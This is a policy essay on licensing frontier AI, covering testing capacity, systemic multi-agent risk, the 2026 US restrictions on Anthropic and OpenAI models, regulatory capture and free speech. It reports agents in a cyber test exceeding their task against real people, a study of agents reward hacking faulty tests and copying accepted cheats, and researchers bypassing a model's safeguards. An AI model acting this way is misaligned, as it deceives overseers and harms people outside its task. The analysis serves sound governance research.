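Guha and colleagues argue that regulation with sound aims can still fail if the agency lacks the means to carry it out, and they give food labels as one example. In 1994 American government auditors concluded that the accuracy of nutrition information on about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. The Department of Agriculture and the FDA had both stopped randomly sampling food. An AI agency that only read developers' test reports would likewise depend on the developers for their accuracy. Stanford HAI estimates that establishing a dedicated licensing agency, with criteria for coverage and standards for testing before release, would take months or even years.

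Britain has a head start in testing. AISI, a directorate of the science ministry founded in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years or so. It recruited over 30 technical staff early on, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and advertises "priority access to top models". But it is a research body and cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. Its research partnership with Google DeepMind is based on a memorandum of understanding.

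In the United States, CAISI also depends on developers' cooperation. The Hoover Institution notes that the June 2026 order on voluntary review rules out interpreting it as authorizing mandatory licensing. Congress could authorize mandatory licensing, but the shortage of specialists would remain.

Even when assessors have close access to a developer, others may not be able to check their evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR high-level access but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. A licensing agency should be entitled to see the full evidence and should be responsible for keeping commercial secrets confidential.

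Testing can also be dangerous. During one of AISI's cyber tests, agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring, then resumed most of its work around the start of October. Such a pause leaves a gap in a research body's knowledge, but it would force a licensing agency to either delay every new model or approve models without the test. To avoid both, the agency would need a second laboratory whose results it could accept.

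### Withholding approval when the evidence is weak

Supporters of licensing can argue that all these difficulties are a reason for the regulator to refuse approval when nobody can show that a model is safe. They can add that refusal gives developers a reason to pay for better tests, which they have little reason to do if they can release a model on weak evidence.

The second point is persuasive, but the first does not follow from weak measurement alone. If a test is worthless, the regulator is left with the risk it estimated beforehand. In the earlier example, a model with a 2 per cent risk has an expected value of −$2 billion, so refusal is slightly better. At a 1 per cent risk the expected value is $49 billion, and the regulator should approve the model even without a useful test. Supporters of refusal therefore need a reason other than the lack of a good test to think that the initial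 risk is high. A large jump in a new model's cyber skills could be such a reason.

Refusing release also leaves the model in use inside the company and removes the evidence that wider use would provide. Suppose Heron does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks. There is about a 74 per cent chance that a test of 3,000 tasks would turn up no failures, while a limited release covering a million tasks would probably reveal about a hundred. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues on similar grounds for staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation, with pre-release tests as only part of the evidence.

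A trial of this kind suits purchasing agents that sometimes pay the wrong supplier. It would be reckless for a model that might help someone make a pathogen, because the first failure could be catastrophic. It is impossible for an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw the model once it is released. In both cases a regulator has good reason to insist on strong evidence before release, even if that means refusing some harmless models.

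## Do checks on single models catch risks that arise between many?

Even a perfect test of Heron, Northgate's imaginary model, would not show what happens when thousands of copies interact with one another and with rivals' agents. Hammond, Chan and colleagues observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that companies develop and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will increasingly interact.

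Researchers have found the same problem in markets, cities and insect colonies. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) apply that research to AI. They quote Herbert Simon's point from 1962 that someone who knows every part of a complex system, and the rules by which they interact, may still struggle to predict how the whole will behave. In one of their examples, a power cut takes down internet connections, which causes further power cuts.

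### One model behind a thousand firms

The earlier example had a thousand agents, each with a 1 per cent daily chance of failing. An inspector who tested them one at a time could not tell whether they would fail independently or whether their shared model would make them all fail together. Suppose each agent is a different firm's purchasing system, and the shared model is Heron.

The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but the damage is greater when all the firms fail together, because customers can't switch to another firm. When only 10 fail, their customers can turn to the other 990. The table therefore assumes that damage grows with the square of the number of firms that fail. It also includes a middle case, in which the firms divide equally among ten models that fail independently.

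| | Average failures per day | Chance that more than 100 firms fail | Expected damage (independent systems = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent systems | 10 | Practically zero | 1 |
| Ten models, 100 firms on each | 10 | 0.4 per cent | 10 |
| One shared model | 10 | 1 per cent | 91 |

With ten models, at least one fails on nearly one day in ten, but usually only 100 firms fail with it. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, two Federal Reserve economists prove more generally that the risk from a shared model does not shrink as more agents use it.

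Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. The airlines and hospitals were hit together because they had bought the same product, not because the fault spread from one to another. A bug in CrowdStrike's own checking software had let the update through.

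In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms used AI from outside suppliers (Wraight, 2026). The figure does not show how many of those systems share a model, which is what a supervisor would most need to know.

### Failures that pass from agent to agent

A failure can also spread between agents that have different models and owners. Suppose each failing agent influences k others, and each of those fails as a result with probability p. One failure then causes kp more on average, those cause (kp)², and so on. If kp is below 1, the chain dies out, and its average length is:

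total failures = 1 + kp + (kp)² + … = 1 / (1 − kp)

If k is 6 and p is 0.1, kp is 0.6 and one failure leads to 2.5 in total, including itself. At p = 0.15, the total is 10. At p = 0.2, kp is 1.2 and the formula no longer applies, because each step is larger than the one before. If agents influence others at random in a large network, about 63 per cent of chains still die out by chance. The rest reach about 31 per cent of all agents.

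A small increase in p can therefore turn a minor problem into a disaster. Someone testing one agent alone cannot measure k, because it depends on the network. They can measure p only by exposing the agent to another agent's failure.

The Federal Reserve economists add that agents can spread failures both through technical links, such as shared passwords, and by persuading one another. Under certain conditions, the two rates of spread add up. If technical links contribute 0.7 to kp and persuasion contributes 0.5, an auditor who checks only the technical links will think the network is safe when the total is 1.2.

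Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If infections double at each step, for instance, it takes 20 steps to reach a million agents and only one more to reach two million.

### Agents that copy a cheat

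In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured something close to p in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents (an agent that worked in several rounds is counted once for each). Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer. An agent that could not finish honestly was supposed to stop and explain why.

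Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. When agents could open a file showing their teammates' earlier work, 4 per cent cheated if the file contained only honest work, but 94 per cent did if it contained a cheat labelled as accepted. The model was the same in each case, so a regulator who tested it alone would have badly underestimated how often it would cheat when it could see that a teammate's cheating had been accepted.

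Catching the cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file cheated themselves. The timing of a warning also mattered. When an honest agent posted one, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82 per cent did if the file already showed it as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Warnings from the honest agents held it to 12 per cent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others.

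Contagion cannot explain all of this. At most six of the 191 other agents in a network (about 3 per cent) could see the planted cheat at first, so most of the early cheating must have started in some other way. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail was enough to raise cheating from 0 to 14 per cent. The network results therefore do not give a clean estimate of kp. The experiments that changed only the contents of the file are better evidence that agents copy one another.

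The results may not apply widely. Of the agents, 16,129 ran on one OpenAI model, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

That last result is encouraging because it suggests that developers can make p very low. Regulators could check whether they have by showing a model other agents' graded work during its evaluation, as Vaid recommends. Such tests of single models would catch some of the risk, but not the part that depends on the network.

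### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, an agent's action changes the conditions that other agents respond to, and their responses then affect the first agent. Hammond and colleagues mention two simple pricing programs on Amazon that drove the price of a biology textbook up to $24 million in 2011. Suppose one program always charges 27 per cent more than its rival, and the rival always charges slightly less than the first program. Each program follows a reasonable rule, but the price of a $50 book reaches $24 million in about 55 rounds.

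Financial markets can spiral out of control much faster. On 6 May 2010, American shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Regulators found that one investment company had used a program to sell $4.1 billion of share futures at a pace tied to recent trading volume, without regard to price. High-speed trading programs bought the futures and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the selling program sold even faster. Later studies concluded that the high-speed programs made the crash worse but did not cause it. Prices recovered most of their losses the same afternoon.

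### Collusion and conflict

From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted pricing software that responds to rivals' prices. Stephanie Assad and three colleagues studied areas with only two competing stations and found that profit margins did not change when one station adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent when both did. The figure is uncertain because the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from changes in their pricing, but the study shows how a program that is harmless on its own can become harmful when a competitor uses similar software. The programs did not need to communicate with each other to have this effect, so monitoring their communications would have revealed nothing.

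Agents can also cooperate to do something each would refuse to do alone. Hammond and colleagues warn that several models, each judged safe in testing, could carry out a cyberattack by dividing it into steps that each look harmless.

Conflict can be just as damaging when agents with different owners compete for the same supply. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each buy 100 boxes of a medicine a month, and manufacturers can deliver 120,000 boxes a month. After a rumour of a shortage, every hospital's purchasing agent orders 30 extra boxes. Orders reach 130,000, which causes a real shortage even though no hospital has more patients. An examiner who checked any single order would probably approve it.

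### From single banks to the whole system

Bank supervisors made a similar mistake before the financial crisis of 2008. They mostly checked whether each bank had enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets and $5 billion of capital, and must keep its capital at 5 per cent of its assets. If it loses $1 billion, it can return to 5 per cent by selling $19 billion of assets and repaying debt. This is prudent for one bank, but if 50 banks do it at once, they try to sell $950 billion of assets, prices fall, and all of them lose more capital.

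After the crisis, governments added macroprudential supervision, which looks at the financial system as a whole. The United States created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, and Britain gave the job to a committee of the Bank of England, which publishes its view of the risks in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Regulators made the largest banks hold extra capital because their failure would do more damage to others. They also began regular stress tests, in which many banks must show that they could survive the same imagined recession.

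Supervisors can still watch the wrong part of the system. In 2022, forced sales by pension funds drove British government bond prices down sharply until the central bank stepped in. This fits the argument in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) that rules which rate systems one by one tend to push harm to where fewer people are looking. Paz offers little data for this, but bank regulation provides some support.

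The Bank of England asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how each would respond to the same severe market shock. It found that some funds were counting on loans that banks did not intend to make, a mismatch it could detect only by comparing different firms' answers.

### What a circuit breaker does

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which stop trading automatically when prices fall too far. American exchanges normally halt for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent in a day, halt again at 13 per cent, and close for the day at 20 per cent. A halt gives people time to find errors and buyers time to arrive. In the 2010 crash, an automatic five-second pause in the futures market was enough for prices to steady.

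A badly designed circuit breaker can make matters worse. In January 2016 China introduced one that paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after 7 per cent. Investors rushed to sell before they lost the chance, the market closed early twice in the first four days, and regulators suspended the rule.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose circuit breakers for AI agents. A sudden jump in the number of transactions between agents, for example, might trigger one. It would start with mild steps, such as slowing the busiest agents, and could end by pausing all non-essential activity. Exempting essential activity is important because stopping the hospitals' purchasing agents for a day might cause the shortage that the pause was meant to prevent.

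A circuit breaker also works only on harm that unfolds slowly enough to interrupt. It cannot undo the theft of a file or the release of instructions for making a pathogen. The Federal Reserve economists conclude that only prevention works against irreversible harm, but they assume that monitoring can never catch the harmful action in time. Monitoring that blocked even half of such actions would be worth having.

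### Measures aimed at the network

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, would also give every agent, including those created by other agents, an identifier that nobody can forge, tied to a verified legal owner. Investigators could then trace a harmful trade to a company. If the register also recorded each agent's underlying model, a supervisor could see how many hospitals would lose their purchasing agents if Heron failed. Criminals would not register their agents, so marketplaces would have to turn away any agent without an identifier.

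Shared incident data would let one company learn from another's failure. Tomašev and colleagues would restrict access to vetted overseers and automated monitors to keep attackers from using the reports. Reporting quickly enough is a harder problem. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report most serious incidents. If kp is 1.2 and each step takes an hour, one failure in a large enough network can be expected to lead to about 500,000 new ones in the seventy-second hour alone. A report filed at the deadline would come too late to stop that cascade, though it could help prevent the next one.

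A system-wide stress test could put copies of many firms' agents into a simulated market and then remove a popular model, add an agent that cheats or cut off a supplier. The simulation would have to be realistic enough to predict real behaviour yet cheap enough to run. Hammond and colleagues suggest that smaller models might replace the most expensive ones. They also expect developers to worry about exposing commercial secrets to rivals, so a government institute may need to coordinate the test.

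Regulators could also limit how many essential services depend on one model, though this would lead to more failures if the alternatives are worse. Suppose half of the 1,000 firms move from Heron to a model that fails twice as often. The average number of failures rises from 10 to 15 a day, but the chance that all the firms fail together drops from 1 per cent to 0.02 per cent, provided that the models fail independently. Models trained on similar data may not fail independently. A limit on dependence would also do little to prevent herding, because the Federal Reserve economists show that agents with entirely different models can still herd if they follow one another more closely in a crisis.

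The most ambitious idea in *Distributional AGI Safety* is to have agents trade inside controlled markets, connected to the open internet and real financial systems only through monitored channels. The operator could charge agents for harm they cause others, such as by filling a shared database with duplicates. It could also require a deposit that agents would forfeit for malicious behaviour, and block direct contact between parts of the market.

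Tomašev and colleagues recognise that agents are valuable because they affect the real world, so every channel that makes them useful could also let a failure reach it. People could check the important decisions, but not as fast as a busy market makes them. The related paper *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that high-risk sectors may need to test agents in a fully closed market first. That seems practical, but moving the agents that already work on the open internet into controlled markets would be much harder.

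### Who has authority over the network

Self-regulation leaves a gap because no developer can see or control its rivals' agents. Hammond and colleagues expect companies to build protocols that let agents communicate, because these make agents more useful, but to underinvest in tools for monitoring and reporting incidents. A company that paid for such tools would bear the full cost but share the benefit with everyone on the network.

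Licensing can make each model safer, and a licence could require identifiers, incident reports and participation in stress tests. But an agency that approves models one at a time has no reason to notice that 90 per cent of hospitals have chosen the same one. Licensing could even increase this dependence on a few models, because if only three have licences, more firms will share each of them. Agents built on older or smaller models might not need a licence.

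| Body | What it can reach | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| A company that uses agents | Its own agents | Everyone else's |
| The operator of a marketplace | Every agent that trades there | Agents that deal elsewhere |
| The European Commission's AI Office | Providers of general-purpose models | The network that forms between users' agents |
| Britain's financial authorities | Financial firms and their designated suppliers | Agents outside finance |
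| The US Financial Stability Oversight Council | Financial companies that could threaten the system | AI developers, unless finance is their main business |

British finance has gone furthest. The government can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten financial stability, and three regulators then oversee it jointly. International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* names the first four as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that five more followed in November, making nine. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how firms cope with disruption.

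That test is mainly about cyberattacks and interrupted services, not trading agents that move together. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that the existing system-wide tools address human failures, not failures that emerge between agents. Sectors outside finance usually have no equivalent body. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, describes the open internet as a setting where agents interact without a central governing authority.

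A body with that authority would need to act early. Kolt and colleagues compare the problem to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. Similarly, pausing a group of agents after the first ten failures might stop a cascade that nobody could contain an hour later. But most chains of failures die out on their own, even when kp is 1.2, so the body would often halt businesses that were in no danger.

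## Can governments be trusted with power over releases?

An official who can halt AI systems on early evidence will sometimes halt the wrong ones, and could do so deliberately. The United States has no licensing law for AI, but in the summer of 2026 its government decided when Anthropic and OpenAI could offer their best models to the public. This is the closest the country has come to trying out licensing.

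### From Mythos to an unpublished framework

In April, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, and the White House began drafting an executive order. By late May, the White House had invited AI executives to the signing and then cancelled it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" on America's lead over China. The draft would have let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before its first limited release. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the maximum to 30 days.

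Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The government can also help a developer choose the "trusted partners" who get a model early. Participation is voluntary, and a clause states that this section of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing. But another clause preserves all the powers federal agencies already have under other laws.

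Ten days later the government used one of those powers. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of a new model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for trusted cyber defenders. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use either version. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

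On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. But Axios's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) says it was unclear which changes had satisfied the department.

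Anthropic's own *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. The company trained a new filter against the technique that had alarmed the government. The filter blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models, prompt warnings about serious ways round its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work on a voluntary industry-wide standard.

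OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress writes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that officials cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and that the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

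### The government's reasons

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

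The two sides disagreed about how much this mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes Sacks's claims that the technique could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaws minor. It later reported that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. It also said the government's testers at CAISI considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

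Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the letter before a House committee in July. He testified that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and did not require a review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026).

Acting quickly can be worthwhile even if it reduces the risk only slightly. The earlier figures were a $100 billion benefit and a $5 trillion disaster. If the benefit is spread evenly over 15 months on sale, an 18-day shutdown loses about $4 billion of it, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than 0.08 percentage points. But if attackers could get the same help from other models, shutting down Fable would hardly have reduced the risk. The calculation also leaves out the loss to allied governments, which were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's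 *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

The department's legal authority was also doubtful. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but a person who sends Fable a prompt never sees its parameters or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the exchange as a release. Mayer Brown cites three opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which the export-control bureau said that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. Rozenshtein nevertheless thinks the legal framework is at least plausible on its face.

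### Arbitrary and political use

Critics from different political sides have objected to the secrecy. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the supposedly voluntary order created an involuntary approval system. He mainly complains that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval.

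Adam Conner, of the liberal Center for American Progress, worries more about favouritism. A president could secretly give one party's campaign early access to a powerful model, or hold back a model that competes with a company in which the president's family has invested. Conner does not allege that either has happened. Conner also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

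The strongest evidence of political misuse comes from an earlier dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

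The government's only written rationale was a four-page memorandum complaining of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Days before the ban, Hegseth had suggested invoking a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security. The ruling shows that senior officials had already used national-security powers to punish an AI developer for its views. It does not cover the June export controls, which came from a different department under a different law, but Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter.

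OpenAI's experience is some evidence that the government was not simply pursuing a vendetta against Anthropic. The government restricted GPT-5.6 for 12 days, not much less than the 18 days for Anthropic's models, which suggests that officials were worried about cyber abilities in general. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a binding order three days after its own. OpenAI also had good reason to agree, because it had just seen Anthropic receive that order. Kessler later told Congress that developers who ignored the voluntary process now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models.

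Supporters of licensing can reply that the government blocked a model even without a legal veto. The administration had disclaimed licensing only ten days before the letter. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a supporter of AI oversight, criticises the government for choosing the "least answerable" instrument it had. The reply is persuasive about emergencies, but a full licensing system would also have officials rule on every covered release, giving them many more chances to help friends and punish enemies.

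### Capture and barriers to entry

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve some or all of the firms it oversees instead of the public. Licensing can help large firms even when the regulator is honest, because they can afford it more easily than small firms can.

Suppose approval costs $50 million. That is about 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for Northgate, which takes in $40 billion, and half for a start-up with revenue of $100 million. If the cost deters a start-up that would have taken 1 per cent of Northgate's sales, Northgate keeps $400 million of revenue a year, half of it profit. It would therefore gain from the licensing rule even after paying for its own approval. This is a reason to be wary when large developers ask for regulation, as the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all did within five weeks that summer. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*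 notes that their companies already have the lawyers and government contacts to handle certification, while start-ups and open-source developers do not.

Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) bases its objection on its author's experience chairing the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. The author found that licensing protected the holders from competition and gave them political power, which they used to weaken the public duties attached to their licences. The author also expects "pirate AI", built on freely available models, to escape licensing much as pirate radio does.

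Radio is an imperfect comparison, however. Two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place without interfering, so a licence for one must exclude the other, whereas an AI regulator could approve any number of safe models. A better comparison may be the same essay's example of a talking Elmo toy, which had to meet FCC limits on radio signals that any toymaker could meet. The author would also apply standards of behaviour to all AI, not just the largest models. This could burden small companies more than licensing only frontier models would.

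Economic research gives some support to the worry that licensing limits entry. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared occupations across American state borders and estimated that licensing an occupation reduces the number of people working in it by 17 to 27 per cent. Simeon Djankov and three colleagues compared the rules for starting a business in 85 countries. Countries with heavier rules had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but not better products. These findings concern workers and ordinary business permits, so they are weak evidence about whether the benefits of a test for catastrophic risk would outweigh its drawbacks.

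Medical devices are a closer comparison to AI. Ariel Dora Stern found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk device in the United States waited about seven months (34 per cent) longer than the next company. Small firms were less likely to go first. The delay had little to do with how new the technology was, and approval became much faster once the regulator published objective guidelines. This suggests that much of the barrier comes from not knowing the requirements, which supports Ball's complaint.

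An exemption for smaller developers would also help, and Anthropic's licensing proposal includes one. It would not prevent lobbying by the developers who still need licences, but they do not always lobby for stricter rules. In May, technology leaders pressed the White House to abandon a voluntary review, and the revised order included a shorter one.

The Amazon report raises a different problem because it came from a competitor. Amazon sells its own AI models, though it also invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. It may have acted from real concern, since an investor has little reason to damage its own investment, but another rival might have worse motives. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government can now switch off a model whenever a vulnerability surfaces, regardless of who makes the claim. A regulator should therefore confirm a competitor's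 report with its own tests before acting, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

### Prior restraint and free speech

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume such orders are unconstitutional, and some critics think the same presumption applies to restrictions on AI models.

The argument goes back to the 1990s, when the US government required an export licence for strong encryption software. Daniel Bernstein sued because the rule stopped him from freely publishing an encryption program called Snuffle, and won on the ground that its source code was speech. EFF, a digital-rights group that challenged those controls, says restrictions on AI models raise the same concerns.

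*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which favours restricting dangerous models, predicts that the courts will treat the parts of AI differently. The training algorithms that engineers write and discuss would probably count as speech, as would text that a person produces with a model. The model's parameters probably would not, because they are machine instructions that no human can read. The Supreme Court has not settled any of these questions.

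If a restriction does affect speech, its legality depends heavily on its form. To stop a publication outright, the government must show that it would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The government failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a court did block a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped that case after a newspaper published similar information, so even a lawful ban may achieve little once several people know the secret.

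Licensing faces an easier test. Mark and Scher explain that courts can accept a licensing scheme for expression if it sets clear standards, requires prompt decisions, allows judicial review, and makes the government justify any refusal. The June letter would probably not meet the first condition, because neither Anthropic nor its rivals knew what standard they had to satisfy.

The burden of proof is a problem for licensing more generally. Supporters of licensing want a developer to prove that a model is safe, whereas this rule would make the government defend a refusal. A law could divide the burden by requiring the developer to submit a safety case and the agency to show a court where it falls short. But the agency might lose when the evidence is inconclusive, which is when supporters most want it to win.

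Courts will also treat rules that target a model's output differently from rules that, for example, require developers to protect its parameters from theft. If a rule required models to refuse to give instructions for making a pathogen, the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could show this. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government ban conflict-resolution training for designated terrorist groups, without proof that either group in the case planned an imminent attack on the United States. Judges may find loss of control over AI too speculative to justify similar restrictions on output.

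The free-speech objection is strongest when officials use safety as a pretext. A president who can delay a model for weeks can also press its developer to change the model's answers about politics. Conner thinks the current administration might secretly make such demands, and Adam Thierer warned that the June order could lead to control over content. A licensing law should therefore list the dangers officials may consider and forbid them to consider the political views in a model's answers.

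### What a licensing law would need

The events of 2026 are mainly evidence against licensing that has no basis in law. According to War on the Rocks, the failure was the lack of a trusted process for evaluating the claim against Fable and choosing a proportionate remedy. Anthropic took a similar view in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), made the day it received the letter. It said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

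| Safeguard | What happened in 2026 | What a statute could require |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Officials used a classified benchmark and withheld the August framework | Public danger thresholds, with only the test questions kept secret |
| Time limits | The restrictions lasted 18 days for Anthropic and 12 for OpenAI | A fixed expiry date, with new findings for each renewal |
| Written reasons | By Anthropic's account, the letter gave no specific details of the concern | The evidence, given to the developer in time to reply |
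| Court review | A customer sued 11 days after the letter | A quick hearing before a judge who can read the secret evidence |
| Reports to the legislature | Members of Congress had to write to officials and question them | Prompt notice of every restriction and the reasons for it |

Anthropic and several partners have begun drafting criteria for one kind of danger, techniques that get round a model's safeguards. Each technique would get a score for how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill it needs and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first measure. An agency could adopt this scale, but it should do its own scoring, since a developer has an interest in a low score.

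Written reasons can prevent mistakes as well as abuse. In the memorandum behind the supply-chain designation, officials wrongly assumed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The company had no access to the models after the military installed them, and the government did not defend the claim in court. If officials had shown Anthropic the memorandum first, the company could have corrected the error. In a real emergency, the hearing can follow the restriction, as it does for the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders.

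Court review is valuable but slow. The final ruling on the supply-chain designation came six months after the ban, and Anthropic relied on a temporary injunction until then. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security. For a restriction that lasts a few weeks, an expiry date may protect a developer better than a lawsuit, if officials cannot renew the restriction without new evidence.

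Congress has its own reasons to want notice. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government increasingly made policy through private letters to individual companies. Conner would go further and consider letting Congress overturn a restriction. That would check a president who abused the power, but a vote on one company's model would invite the kind of lobbying that stopped the May order. Regular reports would carry less of this risk and let legislators compare how officials treated different companies.

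None of these safeguards would help much if officials could avoid them by using another law, such as export controls. A licensing statute would therefore need a clause, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, that makes the statute's own procedure the only way to block a model over the dangers the statute covers.

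## Capability limits and the problem of borders

Licensing is based on the assumption that a careful enough developer can earn a licence. Some people think nobody could yet earn one for the most powerful systems that companies hope to build. Others would set a limit on capability and raise it as safety research improves. A licensing law or a capability limit would bind only the countries or companies that accepted it, while anyone can download an open-weight model from abroad.

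### Systems that nobody should build yet

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre argues that companies should stop well short of superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. He thinks companies should not build AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of top human experts. A program that designs proteins better than any chemist is intelligent but not general, so it is within his limit. Aguirre calls such systems "Tool AI" and thinks they could transform medicine and science without replacing people.

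A system with all three properties would pursue goals of its own and work much faster than its overseers, who could neither predict nor control it. Aguirre adds that many of the dangers would remain even if the system did exactly what its owners wanted. A company or government with obedient superhuman AI could take power from everyone else, and a rival state might go to war to prevent that. A safety case for one model could not rule out these dangers, so Aguirre wants governments to cap computation as well as require licences. One cap would apply to training AI and another to running it, which would limit how fast a system can act.

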